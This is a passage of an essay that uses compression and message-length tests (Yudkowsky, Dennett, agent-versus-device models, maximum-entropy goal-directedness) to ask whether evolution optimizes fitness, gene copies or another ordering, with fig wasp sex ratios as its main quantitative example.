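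Tests on bacteria can't easily distinguish an ordering by gene copies from an ordering by fitness. A dividing cell copies nearly all of its genes together, so both orderings pass many of the same tests. Meiotic drive in mice does separate them, because there selection raises the number of copies of a gene even though this harms the mice's young.

Cheating can raise an individual's fitness while lowering the population's. Some bacteria release enzymes that break down food for all the cells nearby, and a mutant that makes no enzyme saves resources but still gets the food. Bachmann and colleagues' review reports that such cheats can take over, and that this can reduce both the population's growth rate and its yield. The mutant variant's share still rises, so the share ordering is robust in this case, but mean fitness is not.

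Ranking outcomes by the share of one variant, such as the thrifty one, works in droplets but fails in the flask, where the fast variant wins. A gene-copy ordering that works in both places needs a rule for choosing which variant to count. The obvious rule is to choose whichever variant the conditions favour, but that reintroduces fitness.

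## Can compression of the evidence pick out one ordering?

Selection keeps raising fitness in conditions where it stops raising growth speed or energy use. But a plain account of mutation, inheritance and death might describe the same events equally well, so biologists may gain nothing by treating fitness as a goal. One way to choose between the rival descriptions is to write each out in full and see which is shortest.

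### The message-length test

Yudkowsky proposed this test in *Measuring Optimization Power* to explain how anyone can know, when 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, that no mind wanted exactly that string. He imagines one person sending another a message about what happened. The message may begin by stating a goal and how powerfully something pursues it, but this is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than it adds. Stating the string itself as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the sender gains nothing.

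For a single outcome, this is nearly the same as subtracting an ordering's length from its score. If the receiver learns that the outcome is among the best 1/1,024 by some ordering, the sender needs 10 fewer bits to identify it, but needs extra bits to state the ordering and the power.

The two tests can give different results when there is more evidence. The sender describes the ordering once and can use it for every later observation, but an observation that the ordering predicts badly takes extra bits to describe. A longer ordering that predicts the observations better can therefore give a shorter total description than a short ordering.

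Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description without the goal. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to claim that it wants to. A penalty on length alone leaves out this comparison with goal-free descriptions.

A commenter on the post objected that improbability by itself is weak evidence for an optimizer. If every optimizer considered would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits counts against optimization, even though it would happen by chance only one time in 1,024. The message-length test can account for this, because a message that specifies a power of 100 bits will describe a 10-bit result very inefficiently.

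### Dennett's patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to decide when a pattern is real. His example is a picture of five black bars on a white background, made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Someone can instead describe the bars and list the dots that break the pattern. A pattern is real, in his view, if some such description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

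If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, so describing the bars still saves some bits. If half are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits and no pattern is left.

A name like "picture F" is very short, but Dennett points out that a system with a name for every possible picture needs names of up to 900 bits. An after-the-fact ordering has the same weakness as a short name.

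He applies the idea to beliefs and desires, which he thinks are real insofar as they help us predict what people do. Two formal methods turn this view into calculations.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some rate of mistakes. Each kind includes many hypotheses, and the method averages how probable they make the observed behaviour. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

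P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent hypotheses and D is the average under the device hypotheses. Since a probability of 2⁻ᵇ corresponds to a description of b bits, the more probable explanation is also the shorter one.

We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and this description doesn't. A thermostat is about as easy to describe by its goal as by its mechanism. A neural network that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by listing its enormous number of weights.

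In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, its goal was one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was in the cell ahead. The table shows three of their results, converted to bits, and the length of a plain list of the moves at 2 bits per move.

| Path | List of moves | Device | Agent |
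|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, by a slow route | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| 100 random steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

The triangle could have reached the balloon in 36 steps, but its slower route still favours a goal. A path that followed the walls was classified as a device, though an onlooker might think the triangle wanted to avoid them.

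For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though neither the agent nor the device explanation does better than listing the moves. Because the method compares only agents with devices, it can favor one even when both fail Yudkowsky's first condition.

It also matters which programs count as devices. If any program is allowed, a device can contain a goal and a general procedure for working out the best action. An agent description can then be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that procedure. Penalizing computing time removes this limit, but then almost anything may look like an agent, because the agent hypotheses are not penalized for the time their planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice.

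*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tested its method only in small grids. Applying the method to evolution would require choosing inputs and outputs, perhaps the environment and the frequencies of gene variants in each generation. It would also require a model of an unskilled optimizer that doesn't plan ahead. Random mistakes would be a poor model, since evolution's failures are often systematic, as when a needed mutation hasn't arisen. The device hypotheses would have to include the best equations that biologists have, because otherwise the goal hypotheses would come out ahead only because the alternatives were weak.

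### Scoring one goal at a time

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, measures how well a given utility function predicts what a system does, rather than whether the system is an agent. Most systems pursue their goals imperfectly, so the method considers every level of success the system could have. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves it as a prediction, to avoid assuming anything more about the system. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best of these predictions does than assuming that all actions are equally likely.

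In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Predicting each move takes 1 bit without the goal and 0.72 bits with it, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits for wanting cheese. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 1 bit, but so does one that always moves away. Applied to evolution, the measure would give "more gene copies" and "fewer gene copies" the same score. The paper suggests making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

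The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every system with a fixed rule gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions, and Kosoy does so by penalizing complexity.

One of their theorems poses a problem for finding evolution's final goal. If a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one, provided the utility function can take any form. So if a mutation affects the number of gene copies a hundred generations from now only through the number in the next generation, evolution must score at least as high for the next generation.

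The measure also requires trying out other behaviours in the same environment, so observation alone isn't enough. Biologists can do this to some extent with bacteria or insects but not with the history of life. Giving all actions equal chances would also be a poor baseline, so drift or unselected mutation would have to replace it.

### Sons and daughters in fig wasps

Sex ratios offer a quantitative biological test. Fisher's explanation of equal numbers of males and females assumes that males compete for mates throughout the population. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) worked out what happens when they compete only with nearby males. In his model, a fixed number of mothers, n, lay eggs in one patch. Their offspring mate there, and then only the mated daughters leave.

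Take two mothers with 100 eggs each, and count each mother's daughters plus the females that her sons mate with. If both have 50 sons, each scores 50 + 50 = 100. If one switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters, and her sons are a third of the males and get a third of the 125 females, so she scores about 117. Once both have 25 sons, each scores 150 and neither can gain by changing. The general formula for this unbeatable proportion of sons is

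(n − 1) / 2n.

It gives one quarter for two mothers and approaches one half as n grows. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means she has just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, since any more would only compete with their brothers.

Wasp daughters come from fertilized eggs and sons from unfertilized ones, so when brothers and sisters mate, mothers become more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. This favours daughters further, so the formula needs a correction. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the correction as a factor of (4n − 2)/(4n − 1) when every patch has n mothers. For two mothers, the prediction falls from 1/4 to 3/14.

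Fig wasps fit the model's assumptions well. One or a few females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs in its flowers and die there, so researchers can count the mothers. The offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. The measured values in the table are typical ones from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

| Mothers in the fig | Sons, by Hamilton's formula | Sons, corrected for wasps | Sons, typical measurement |
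|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Many | near 50% | near 50% | near 50% |

This is an impressive match for a formula with no adjustable numbers, though the correction makes the match slightly worse. Listing the sexes of 10,000 wasps from two-mother figs takes 10,000 bits if one knows only that the sexes are equally common, but about 8,170 bits with the corrected formula. The roughly 1,830 bits saved would be enough to encode an explanation of about 385 letters and spaces.

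But a table of the measured percentages would describe these wasps slightly better still, and each percentage takes only about 7 bits to state. The formula is worth including only if it also works for cases outside the table, where it could replace many such tables. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that mothers adjust the sex ratio as the theory predicts in organisms ranging from malaria parasites to fig wasps.

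Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated the fit, partly because most studies report averages although the theory is about individual mothers. If half the mothers in two-mother figs had 10% sons and the other half had 40%, the average would be 25%, but no mother would be following the prediction. They add that the theory gives no exact sex ratio for figs with a single mother, where the ratio is most extreme and a good prediction would save the most bits.

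Some observations also plainly don't fit the theory. It predicts that a female *Nasonia*, a wasp that lays its eggs on other insects, will have fewer sons if she has mated with her brother. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004) report in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment* that females make no such change. According to *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, some species have very few sons even when many mothers share a patch.

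Other evidence has already been used to build the theory. Researchers had found that the sex ratio in certain wasps is affected when mothers share a patch with their sisters, and Gardner and Hardy (2020) then derived predictions for such mothers in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*. Their result agrees with the earlier finding, but by Yudkowsky's measure it needs to predict new cases to provide a net gain in compression.

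### A rule that counts no rivals

Fig wasps may get close to the predicted sex ratios by following a simple rule. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) let mothers of five species lay for one hour and then killed the mothers. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers laid for their whole lives. The mothers lay most of their sons first. When several mothers share a fig, each lays fewer eggs, so the early sons make up a larger share of her offspring.

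Suppose every mother lays 20 sons and then only daughters. If she lays 200 eggs alone, 80 with one rival and 50 with three, she has 10%, 25% and 40% sons without detecting anyone else. The egg counts are invented, but with them the rule reproduces the measurements exactly. The rule is a device in the sense of Orseau and colleagues, and it seems to describe the mother better than a goal does.

It is less clear that the rule describes evolution better. It doesn't explain why sons come first or why there are 20 of them rather than 100, and fitness helps explain both. Greeff and Kjellberg report that if mothers know how their clutch compares with the others in the patch, then under the theory they do best by laying a fixed number of sons, followed by daughters. They also calculate that most of the benefit comes from simply having few sons. In one example, a lone mother with 10% sons is 80% fitter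 than one with 50% sons, while finely adjusting the share of sons to the number of rivals adds much less.

Researchers could distinguish between the two descriptions by breeding fig wasps for hundreds of generations with only one mother in each fig. The rule alone predicts no change, while fitness predicts fewer early sons wherever there were more than the daughters needed. The experiment requires inherited differences in the number of sons, and Greeff and Kjellberg say that no study of fig wasps has looked for them.

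### What the other orderings predict

The next table shows how many bits it takes to list the sexes of 100 wasps with the typical measured ratios, using the predictions of different orderings. It leaves out the bits needed to state each ordering.

| Source of the prediction | Two mothers | Four mothers |
|---|---|---|
| No theory, sexes equally likely | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Fitness, corrected for wasps | 81.7 bits | 97.9 bits |
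| Complexity | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Dissipation, if it favours 10% sons everywhere | 94.4 bits | 142 bits |

**Complexity** gives no reason to expect one sex ratio over another, since a wasp is just as complex whether it has many brothers or few. **Dissipation** is harder to interpret because its prediction may depend on what limits the number of wasps. More daughters can mean more wasps and more heat in the next generation, which favours having as few sons as possible, however many mothers share the fig. With four mothers, that prediction is much worse than having no theory. If the supply of figs limits the number of wasps instead, dissipation may not favour any ratio.

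Counting gene copies gives the same prediction as fitness for most genes, because a gene on an ordinary chromosome does equally well through sons and daughters. The predictions differ for anything that only one sex passes on. *Further notes on sex ratio evolution* describes two factors in *Nasonia* that mothers transmit and sons don't. One is a bacterium that kills male eggs. The other makes females fertilize nearly all their eggs, which therefore become daughters. Counting copies of these factors explains why the mothers have so few sons, but the mother's own fitness doesn't.

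Hamilton treats driving sex chromosomes in the same way. When mating happens in small groups, a Y chromosome that produces only sons can't take over completely, because some females will always mate with a normal brother.

Dissipation might do better than fitness on some evidence, such as the flow of energy through an ecosystem. We can't predict how warm the top of a forest will be from the fact that selection favours reproduction, whereas Schneider and Kay's principle implies that older forests should be cooler. Correctly ordering five surfaces by temperature would save about 7 bits. However, anyone who knows that leaves evaporate water, and that older forests have more leaves, could predict the same order without assuming that evolution has a goal. Paltridge's principle gives an actual figure, but for air and oceans, which don't evolve by natural selection.

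Comparisons between ancestors and descendants provide separate evidence about complexity. But if 60 of 100 comparisons show an increase, telling the receiver to expect increases 60% of the time shortens the list of results by only 2.9 bits, which is less than it takes to send the words "complexity tends to rise".

### Equations without a goal

Population genetics is the strongest alternative to all of these orderings. If a variant with a 10% advantage starts at 1% of a large population, its ratio to the other variants grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it reaches half the population after about 48 generations. This equation predicts the variant's share in every generation, while the goal "evolution multiplies this variant" predicts only that the share will rise and where it will end up. Adding that goal to the equation makes the message longer and predicts nothing new.

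Hamilton used equations like this for driving chromosomes. He calculated that if one Y in 1,000 were driving at the start, the expected number of females would fall below one by the 15th generation. A driving X would spread about a third as fast.

Even his formula for sons doesn't strictly need a goal, because one can define the unbeatable ratio as the one at which no mutant with a different ratio spreads. A population at that ratio also doesn't rank highest in total reproduction. If both mothers in the example had only 10 sons, each would score 180 instead of 150, but a mutant with 25 sons would then score 193. The unbeatable ratio is only a best response, like defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

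Yudkowsky replies to mechanical explanations in general that goals are useful when we can predict the end but not the steps. Nobody knows which mutations affected fig wasps' sex ratios, when these arose or how large their effects were, so nobody can calculate the course their evolution took. Yet Hamilton could roughly predict the final sex ratio from the number of mothers alone. Similarly, different mutations arose in each of Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria, but all twelve became fitter.

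Dennett gives an extreme example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. An arrangement of trillions of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but someone who recognizes the chess player can guess its next move without calculating trillions of cells many thousands of times. Describing the arrangement as a chess player saves calculation but leads to occasional errors. It isn't a shorter way to specify every cell, since the rule and the starting grid already do that.

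So the case for attributing a goal to a system depends on who is describing the system and what they can calculate. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains as moving parts, without needing to attribute goals to them.

For observers with ordinary abilities, more than one goal may pass the compression test. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both make money, and he thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. Total message length can settle such a dispute for a fixed body of evidence, but the preferred pattern can change when the evidence changes. Suppose mothers normally have 25% sons, and that it takes 100 bits to describe a factor that eliminates sons in 1% of broods. If a biologist's records contain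 one all-daughter brood of 100 wasps, the message is shorter when that brood is treated as an exception to organisms' fitness. After three or four such broods, counting copies of the factor gives the shorter message.
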